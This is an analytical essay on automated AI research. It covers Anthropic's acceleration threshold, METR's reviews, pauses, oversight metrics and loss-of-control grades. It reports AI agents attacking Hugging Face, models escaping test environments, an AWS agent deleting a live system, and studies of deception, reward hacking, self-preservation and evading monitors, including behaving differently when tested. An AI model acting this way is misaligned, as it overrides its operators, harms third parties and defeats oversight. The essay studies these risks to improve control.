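Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used an updated threshold for automated research, based on how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted by Brinsa). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

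At exactly twice the baseline, a company makes two years of ordinary progress in 12 months. At 1.97 times the baseline it needs

24 / 1.97 ≈ 12.2 months

or five or six days more. No existing measurement can tell these apart. METR's own interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the measurement of current progress. Under its policy, Anthropic compares its current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a company's models now gain 22 points a year on some index. If the company would have expected 10 points without AI, its pace is 2.2 times the baseline. If its best earlier stretch brought 12 points a year, its pace is only about 1.8 times the baseline. If the threshold were a doubling, the company would exceed it only under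 the first comparison.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Both findings can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by that date. In November, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it seemed to have been crossed already. She was drawing on METR's October assessment of Anthropic, so she may not have disagreed with her colleagues about July.

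Anthropic could keep training and using its models whether or not it had crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have triggered the monitoring plan and the alignment assessments, and some of that work was worth doing at 1.97 anyway. The wording mattered more to people outside the company, because "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that Anthropic had some margin left when, by its own private estimate, it had almost none.

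Anthropic's position then changed over about two weeks. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended version on 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although no current model exceeded it. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, in a further amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement, so anyone who wasn't reading filings for investors could easily have missed it.

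Acting on expectations makes sense because the measurements arrive late. If it takes six months of new models to establish that a trend has changed, a company moving at double speed will have made a year of ordinary progress before it finds out. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they might check a benchmark. The filing does not name the future models or give the expected acceleration, and forecasts for future models were among the material that Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment.

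Anthropic is also considering tightening the policy to keep people in control of frontier model development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November. The company said it had no plans to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight and a sufficient understanding of the process, even if that became technically possible.

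### What reviewers can see and publish

The terms of access affect how much a review is worth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could redact anything or veto publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their critical conclusions. Their best guess was that misaligned models posed a low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

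METR's access for its assessment of research speed was much better, covering internal data as well as staff. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose where a redaction affected them, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping rivals is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality, who could at least check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

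Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Outside testing has also found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, although METR judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current models would find these gaps very hard to exploit.

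### Slowing down alone

A company can also slow down. Anthropic's policy lets it pause development whenever it sees fit. In October, Mowshowitz took the company's prospectus to mean that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but do little else to slow frontier development unless the whole industry did the same. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that month that Anthropic was preparing a separate policy on the speed of research.

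On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

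Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay. A gap this large is plausible because staff and agents keep finding better algorithms during the delay, which the training run can then use, and other companies continue their own work.

A rough calculation gives the research time lost to the 14-day wait. Suppose a new model would make capabilities research 20% faster than the old one does. During the wait, the company does 14 days of work at the old speed when it could have done 16.8. Making up the missing 2.8 days of work takes about 2.3 days at the new speed. If the new model made research 50% faster, the loss would be just under five days.

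These small numbers mean that the measures do little to slow progress, but also that a company gives up little by adopting them. Two weeks is enough to run many alignment tests before a model can influence its successor, the point at which a hidden flaw would do the most harm. Six weeks of security work is worth two or three days of lost progress if the work succeeds. The estimate also weakens the argument that no company can slow down alone and stay competitive, at least for delays this short. However, it is a forecast of dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out any sales Anthropic may lose while it waits.

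### Slowing down together

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company is in front. In the essay *When AI builds itself*, its institute says a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. If such a system existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause when the others verifiably did.

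Verifying compliance is the main difficulty with a pause, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips that run a chatbot for customers can also train its successor. Detecting a violation would be difficult, and proving that none has occurred would be harder still. Anyone who carried on while the others paused could take the lead, so each party has a strong motive to cheat and to suspect the rest of cheating. The institute points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as a sign that verification is possible in principle, though such arrangements took decades to build.

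Outsiders have also been poor at judging the size of AI training runs. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. If outsiders can't accurately estimate the size of a finished run, they will have trouble detecting a secret one in progress.

Automated research adds a problem of definition. A pause that covered only large training runs would leave companies free to keep improving their algorithms with small experiments. If algorithmic efficiency went on tripling every year, then after a six-month pause the first new run would get

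3^0.5 ≈ 1.7

times as much out of each chip. Part of the delayed progress would arrive at once. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit research as well, and then inspectors would need to know what agents were doing inside each data centre. Counting chips or measuring electricity wouldn't be enough. Companies would be reluctant to show an inspector the experiments they have just persuaded METR not to publish.

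A short, fixed-length pause on large runs is probably more realistic in the near term. It would give less time, but each party would risk less if another cheated.

### The gap between oversight needed and achieved

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for assessing whether oversight is keeping up with automated research. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight capacity is a separate quantity, because a company can have the staff and tools to check research and still not use them.

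Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 decisions a week that deserve a proper check. It has the people and tools to check 600 but checks only 400, which leaves a gap of 600. It could check 200 more with the people and tools it already has. To close the remaining gap of 400, it would need more capacity or fewer such decisions.

Automating AI research makes oversight harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems produce far more work to check, faster progress raises the stakes of each decision, and staff may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents also leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them constantly in ways people would not accept, and they can free researchers' time. The company decides whether researchers spend that time on checking or on more capabilities research.

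Several of the metrics bear directly on the gap.

| Metric | A change that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Agents settle more of the important questions |
| Researchers' use of time | Staff spend a shrinking share of their hours on checking |
| Reviews of past defects | More serious errors get through, or take longer to find |
| Subversion incidents | Agents evade controls or sabotage work more often |
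| Permission lists | Agents can do more without asking |
| Capital's share of R&D spending | Money moves from salaries to compute |

No single metric is reliable. A rise in reported subversion could mean that agents are behaving worse or that monitors have improved. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to read the metrics together, and would worry most if agents were making more of the high-stakes decisions while defects in their work were also rising. They also recommend tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Safety research may speed up less because its progress is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour.

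Some figures would reveal commercial secrets, so the paper suggests reporting them to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the companies, but they could also hide a very large gap at one laboratory if several others were careful.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some similar figures, but neither has set a limit for them, and Bodkin and colleagues object to such metrics for this reason. Their criticism of how companies use metrics is fair, but it is a weak argument against collecting them, because a company can't set a sensible limit on undetected defects before it knows how many it has.

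### Human review as a safeguard and a brake

Having people check AI's work catches errors but also slows the research. If reading a proposed change takes an hour and staff have 1,000 hours a week for it, they can approve at most 1,000 changes a week, however many the agents write. To go faster, a company has to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each change, or let some through unread.

AI reviewers relieve part of the pressure. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, which is impressive because good engineers had missed them. But Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code. If bugs slipped past people at the same rate per line as before, the automated reviewer would have to catch seven-eighths of them to keep the number of incidents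 level. Catching a third would leave more than five times as many incidents as before. The actual increase is probably smaller, since the code and the reviewer have both improved and much of the extra code may be less critical.

People are meanwhile reading less of the code. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found more code but fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer still on code from fleets of automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure because good code needs fewer of them, but people inside the companies also report reading less. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive, and that he barely looked at raw code any more.

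There is also some experimental evidence that using AI can weaken skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average did not save a significant amount of time. Learning an unfamiliar library differs from supervising work in a field one already knows, so the result applies most clearly to junior staff, who would supervise the agents in a few years.

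### Asking staff to explain what they built

Bodkin and colleagues propose an alternative called a comprehension audit, in which staff explain their research without AI's help. Independent auditors embedded in the company choose an important contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible in a meeting like a thesis defence. Someone in the group must understand each key aspect, but no one person needs to know everything.

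Staff need to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how the work was done. They also need to know the main findings and their analysis well. They do not have to explain a neural network's behavior in more depth than the field in general can.

If the group fails, it must stop developing that contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem, though it can appeal. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Because the rule is fixed in advance, it sets a limit that the metrics don't.

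Auditing a sample costs much less than reading everything. How much it can catch depends on how widespread the problem is. If a share f of contributions has nobody who understands it, and auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

assuming that an audit always exposes the failure.

| Contributions nobody understands | Chance of finding one in 10 audits | Chance in 50 audits |
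|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |

Sampling therefore works well for detecting a general loss of understanding but is likely to miss a single unexplained component. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing the contributions that matter most. The prospect of an audit may also help. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues found that people who expected to answer for a decision tended to check automated advice more carefully.

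Staff could also prepare for the audit without changing how they work, by having an AI system teach them the answers the night before. They would still learn something about the work, but from the system they are supposed to check. A misaligned agent could give them a clear and convincing explanation that left out a flaw in the work. Audits of understanding therefore need to run alongside tests of the work itself, and Bodkin and colleagues present these audits as a complement to technical controls on agents.

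The meetings would slow research only slightly. The bigger delay would come from researchers holding back work they couldn't explain. A company whose agents produce eight times as much as its staff can follow would have to slow down or assign some of those agents to make the results easier to understand.

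## When AI assistance becomes loss of control by society

The line between AI assistance and loss of control depends on whether a human decision to change course would take effect, not on how much of the work AI does, because automation and loss of control can each occur without the other. AI is still assisting people as long as they can redirect, correct or stop it without consequences they would find unacceptable. Society has lost control when people can no longer do this through governments, courts and elections, even if a few people inside a company still can.

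### Three grades of lost control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the outcome must be. The EU's code of practice covers any case in which people can't reliably steer, change or switch off a model. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control". For example, one coding agent wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. That might count under the EU's definition, but not under the report's, because people regained control easily.

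Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, dealt with this by separating three grades.

| Grade | Harm | Can people contain it? | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some damage or inconvenience | Yes, easily | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Above about $1.4 billion |
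| Strict loss of control | The worst possible and permanent, such as human extinction | No | About $550 trillion |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They then reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, so they don't count deviation as loss of control.

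The boundary is imprecise, since the least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion and a boundary of $5 billion or $20 billion would have sorted them the same way. A more serious problem is that the taxonomy uses the same cost estimate to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, so a permanent event with a low economic cost has no clear place in it. Society could permanently lose its authority over AI research without any disaster that an economist could price, and the taxonomy leaves this kind of disempowerment out of its scope. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no obvious moment at which it happened, but their grades suit accidents better than a gradual transfer of power.

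### Control over models and control over companies

A company controls its models if they do what its staff intend and stop when told to. Society controls the company if public institutions can find out what it is doing and make it change. Either kind of control can fail while the other holds.

| | Society controls the company | Society does not control the company |
|---|---|---|
| **The company controls its models** | A regulated industry | A few executives hold power that nobody else can check |
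| **The company does not control its models** | A government can order a shutdown, but the company may be unable to carry it out | Nobody is in charge |

Better alignment would not keep a company under society's control, and could make it easier for the company to escape. An organisation that depends on thousands of people needs their cooperation, and some of them will refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Obedient AI systems would do none of these things. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that once a state has automated its key functions, anyone trying to seize power needs the cooperation of fewer people. Even in ordinary use, a model that serves its developer faithfully may be harder for others to direct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's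 instructions because they conflict with its training.

Present law gives society only partial control over AI companies, because it leaves them free to delegate as much research as they like.

### Four questions and three cases

To judge whether people still control a particular piece of AI research, it helps to ask who sets its goals, who can understand the work, who can stop it, and who controls the chips, electricity and money it needs.

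| Question | Engineer using a coding agent | Laboratory where AI leads most projects | System that trains and deploys its successor unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | The engineer | Staff set broad aims; agents choose most of the steps | The system |
| Who can understand the work? | The engineer, after reading it | Some staff, for some of it | Perhaps nobody |
| Who can stop it? | The engineer, at once | Executives, at a growing commercial cost | Whoever notices in time |
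| Who commands the chips, power and money? | The company | The company | The system, until someone takes them back |

The engineer's case is assistance, even when it goes badly. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to fix and chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution. This caused a 13-hour outage, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). The agent had too much access, but people could still see what had happened, repair the damage and take the access away.

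No leading company has said that AI leads most of its projects, though some are moving that way. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct. A laboratory that automated more than this would still be in control by the definition above as long as its executives could halt the work, but if they didn't understand the work, they wouldn't know when to halt it.

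Stopping also becomes more expensive. Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion on compute and infrastructure. If most of its research depended on agents, it could switch them off within minutes but could then struggle to pay its bills. Its executives would have little real control if switching off the agents would bankrupt the company, and a government might hesitate for the same reason if much of the economy relied on the company.

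If an AI system built its successor on the orders of staff who could reverse each step, this would be an extreme version of the automated laboratory. Scribner notes that recursive self-improvement isn't dangerous in itself, and that researchers fear it when combined with a lack of human control. A system that built its successor unasked would have taken over the decision to build the next model, but society would not yet have lost control if someone noticed and could delete the successor.

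Whether anyone notices depends partly on the resources involved. As an illustration, suppose the successor needs a training run of 10^26 operations, on H100 chips that each manage about 10^15 operations a second at best and 40% of that in practice. The run takes

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 70 million chip-hours. That is 32,000 chips for three months, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. An agent loose on the internet would find it very hard to earn or steal so much without attracting attention. Inside Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, the same run would be less than 1.5% of the total. Scarce chips are therefore a good defence against an escaped system and a poor one against a system that still works for its developer. They are a poor defence against cheaper methods too, since an agent that gave an existing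 model some extra training would need far less compute.

### Three routes to harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous. AI's abilities could grow faster than society can adapt, human oversight could weaken, and the checks that stop anyone from gathering too much power could erode. Energy, chips, capital and law would affect each of the three differently.

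| Route to harm | Energy and chips | Capital | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities outrun adaptation | Slow it, but don't stop gains from software | Slows it | Could slow it; at present mostly gives some warning |
| Oversight weakens | Leave it almost untouched | Leaves it untouched, or makes it worse | Could slow or stop it; at present does little |
| Checks on power erode | Slow it overall, but favour whoever has the most chips | Favours the richest companies and states | Could stop it, if it acts early enough |

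AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and administer every dose of a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, though Chan and colleagues note that slow organisations may hold defenders back. A model that can help someone make a pathogen might also appear before the safeguards against misuse.

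A shortage of chips or electricity would give society more time but would not stop the process, because software can keep improving on existing chips. The other obstacles that sceptics of an explosion emphasise, such as factories, clinical trials and supply chains, are less helpful here than in a forecast of economic growth, because they would, for example, delay a vaccine more than the virus it is meant to stop. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will become superhuman at a few subjects, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would also give society more time.

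Physical limits do little to protect oversight, because people may hand research to systems they can't check however fast or slow that research is. Fewer chips would mean fewer agents to watch, but the monitors need chips too, and a company short of compute or money may cut back on them. Only legal limits address the problem directly. One proposal from Chan and colleagues would require companies to run certain tests and automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. This would make it harder for an agent to escape or steal a model, but it would not help staff understand the agent's research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should be.

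Courts, rival companies and rival states can check one another's power only while none can vastly outthink the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A company or official with secret access to a much better model could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

A chip shortage could make this worse. If only a few companies can get enough chips to compete, they gain power over everyone else, and a financial slump that ruined their weaker rivals would leave fewer still. Diffusion, the spread of an ability to others, works against this concentration. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many people put open-source models three to six months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, a lead that short limits what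 anyone can do with it. If the leader's research ran ten times as fast and the others still took three to six months to catch up, the lead would equal two and a half to five years of progress at today's pace.

Open models also have a drawback, because users can sometimes strip away their safeguards. Releasing one can preserve a check on the leading company but also give a dangerous ability to people nobody can restrain. This trade-off has no general answer, but it is a reason to look for checks that don't depend on giving everyone the most capable models. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to strengthen the branches of government that oversee one another, requiring AI systems to obey the law, and giving citizens' groups timely access to tools that can detect abuse. These measures have to be in place before one actor pulls far ahead, since afterwards that actor could ignore them.

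### How good the evidence is

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic review of whether AI systems could escape human control. They examined what 19 studies show about eight properties that theorists link to loss of control. They also judged whether each test measured the intended property, covered all of it, and would carry over to real use.

| Property | What it means | Assessments | Judgement |
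|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the score used for training | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 | Weakly plausible |
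| Autonomous replication | Copying itself and keeping the copies running | 2 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but comes from tests with significant flaws, not that the property is unlikely. Most of the experiments on deception, for example, pushed the model towards it with explicit instructions or a contrived dilemma. No study received the top mark for how well its results would apply to real use. The label also covers very different amounts of evidence, including both the seven assessments of deception and the single study of goal misgeneralisation.

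The ratings depend on how strictly the raters mark. With stricter marking, six of the eight properties become speculative and only deception stays weakly plausible, while more generous marking raises deception and agency to highly plausible. The finding against situational awareness is probably out of date, because the studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier and newer models are better at recognising tests.

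Uuk and colleagues give several reasons to take the risk seriously anyway. The evidence can still improve, but the harm could be irreversible. Theoretical arguments that a capable agent would gather resources and resist shutdown are about more advanced systems than those studied, so weak results from older models don't refute them. Responsible researchers also can't release a model to see whether it escapes, so strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities may never exist.

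The point about responsible research is persuasive because it explains the missing evidence without assuming that the danger is real. But it would apply equally to a danger that didn't exist, so it justifies better tests and monitoring more easily than drastic measures. The review takes roughly this position, recommending that regulators neither dismiss loss of control nor take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, so the cautious verdict is unlikely to reflect a wish to play down the danger.

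The review barely addresses society's control over companies. It covers only AI systems that actively resist their developers. It leaves out the checks on power and what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust until they can no longer intervene effectively.

Another group has tried to combine the warning signs into one number. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models using

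risk = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

Because the factors are multiplied, a model that scores near zero on any one of them gets a low total, even if its other scores are high. The researchers put the models through 400 simulated cases and counted how often each one completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which had similar capabilities, so capability alone doesn't determine the risk.

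This is encouraging, but the simulations were built from the same components as the score, which makes some correlation likely. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. The monitor, GPT-4.1, was also an older model, and a better one would have caught more. The score seems useful for ranking models and finding their weak points, but it can't measure how close any of them is to a real loss of control.

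### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the attack the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's staff had not directed the agents, and Perrigo says they didn't know what was happening for several days.

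OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified, and attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That explanation isn't much more reassuring than an attempt to escape would be, because companies give their agents hard tasks every day.

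The breach was serious, but Booth describes its immediate consequences as limited. It almost certainly cost far less than $1.4 billion, so Stix and colleagues would class it as a deviation, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse. Under a literal reading of the EU's definition, it was a loss of control because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models. The four questions identify the failure more precisely. People had set the goal and owned the chips, but for several days nobody who could have stopped the agents understood what they were doing.

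OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to intervene. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company saw models escaping their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Better monitoring would not have helped, because the company already had the information and the power to stop the test and failed in its judgement.

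Society had even less control. Fortune (2026) describes AI executives demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a full report but gave no date, and its own safety committee oversaw the review. The report was out by 26 August, about five weeks after the disclosure. Constantin says Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed. The public eventually learned a good deal, and Chan and colleagues cite an independent investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research. But much of what outsiders learned depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a less forthcoming company might have told them far less.

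### Signs that the line has been crossed

The clearest sign of lost control would be an order to stop that had no effect. Inside a company, staff might withdraw an agent's access and find it still running, on their own chips or someone else's. At the level of society, a court or regulator might order a company to halt a project and fail because the company couldn't comply, hid the work or was too powerful to punish. Society could also lose control without any order being given, if officials believed a halt was necessary but didn't order one because the economy or the armed forces depended on the systems. This would be easy to miss because, from outside, it would look like a decision not to intervene.

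It may be too late to recover by the time such an order fails. Huang and colleagues stress that loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, so people need earlier signs. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety about what outsiders could detect. They distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that a company or government legitimately installed but that gradually exceeds its role. Outsiders might detect an escaped agent if it made unexpected connections between computers or bought access to the few cloud providers that run frontier models. An agent that ran entirely on its own hardware would leave far fewer traces.

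The agent that exceeds its role is the nearer danger, because current systems already have the abilities it needs. As it proves useful, its operators check it less carefully, lose track of what it has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Outsiders might see signs of this in purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings. Bollinger and colleagues therefore recommend watching how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. They haven't yet tested the signs they propose on a real case, since nobody had confirmed one when they published in June 2026.

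Companies could also test their control before they need it. A laboratory could suspend all its research agents for a week, without warning and under outside supervision. It would record whether every process stopped, whether staff could explain and continue the work, and how much the interruption cost. Inspectors could compare the chips' activity with the jobs that named people had approved. They would have to account for about 99% of Anthropic's compute to notice the $140 million training run in the earlier illustration. A failed drill would be much more informative than a successful one, because a system that aimed to keep running would have good reason to stop when it recognised a test.
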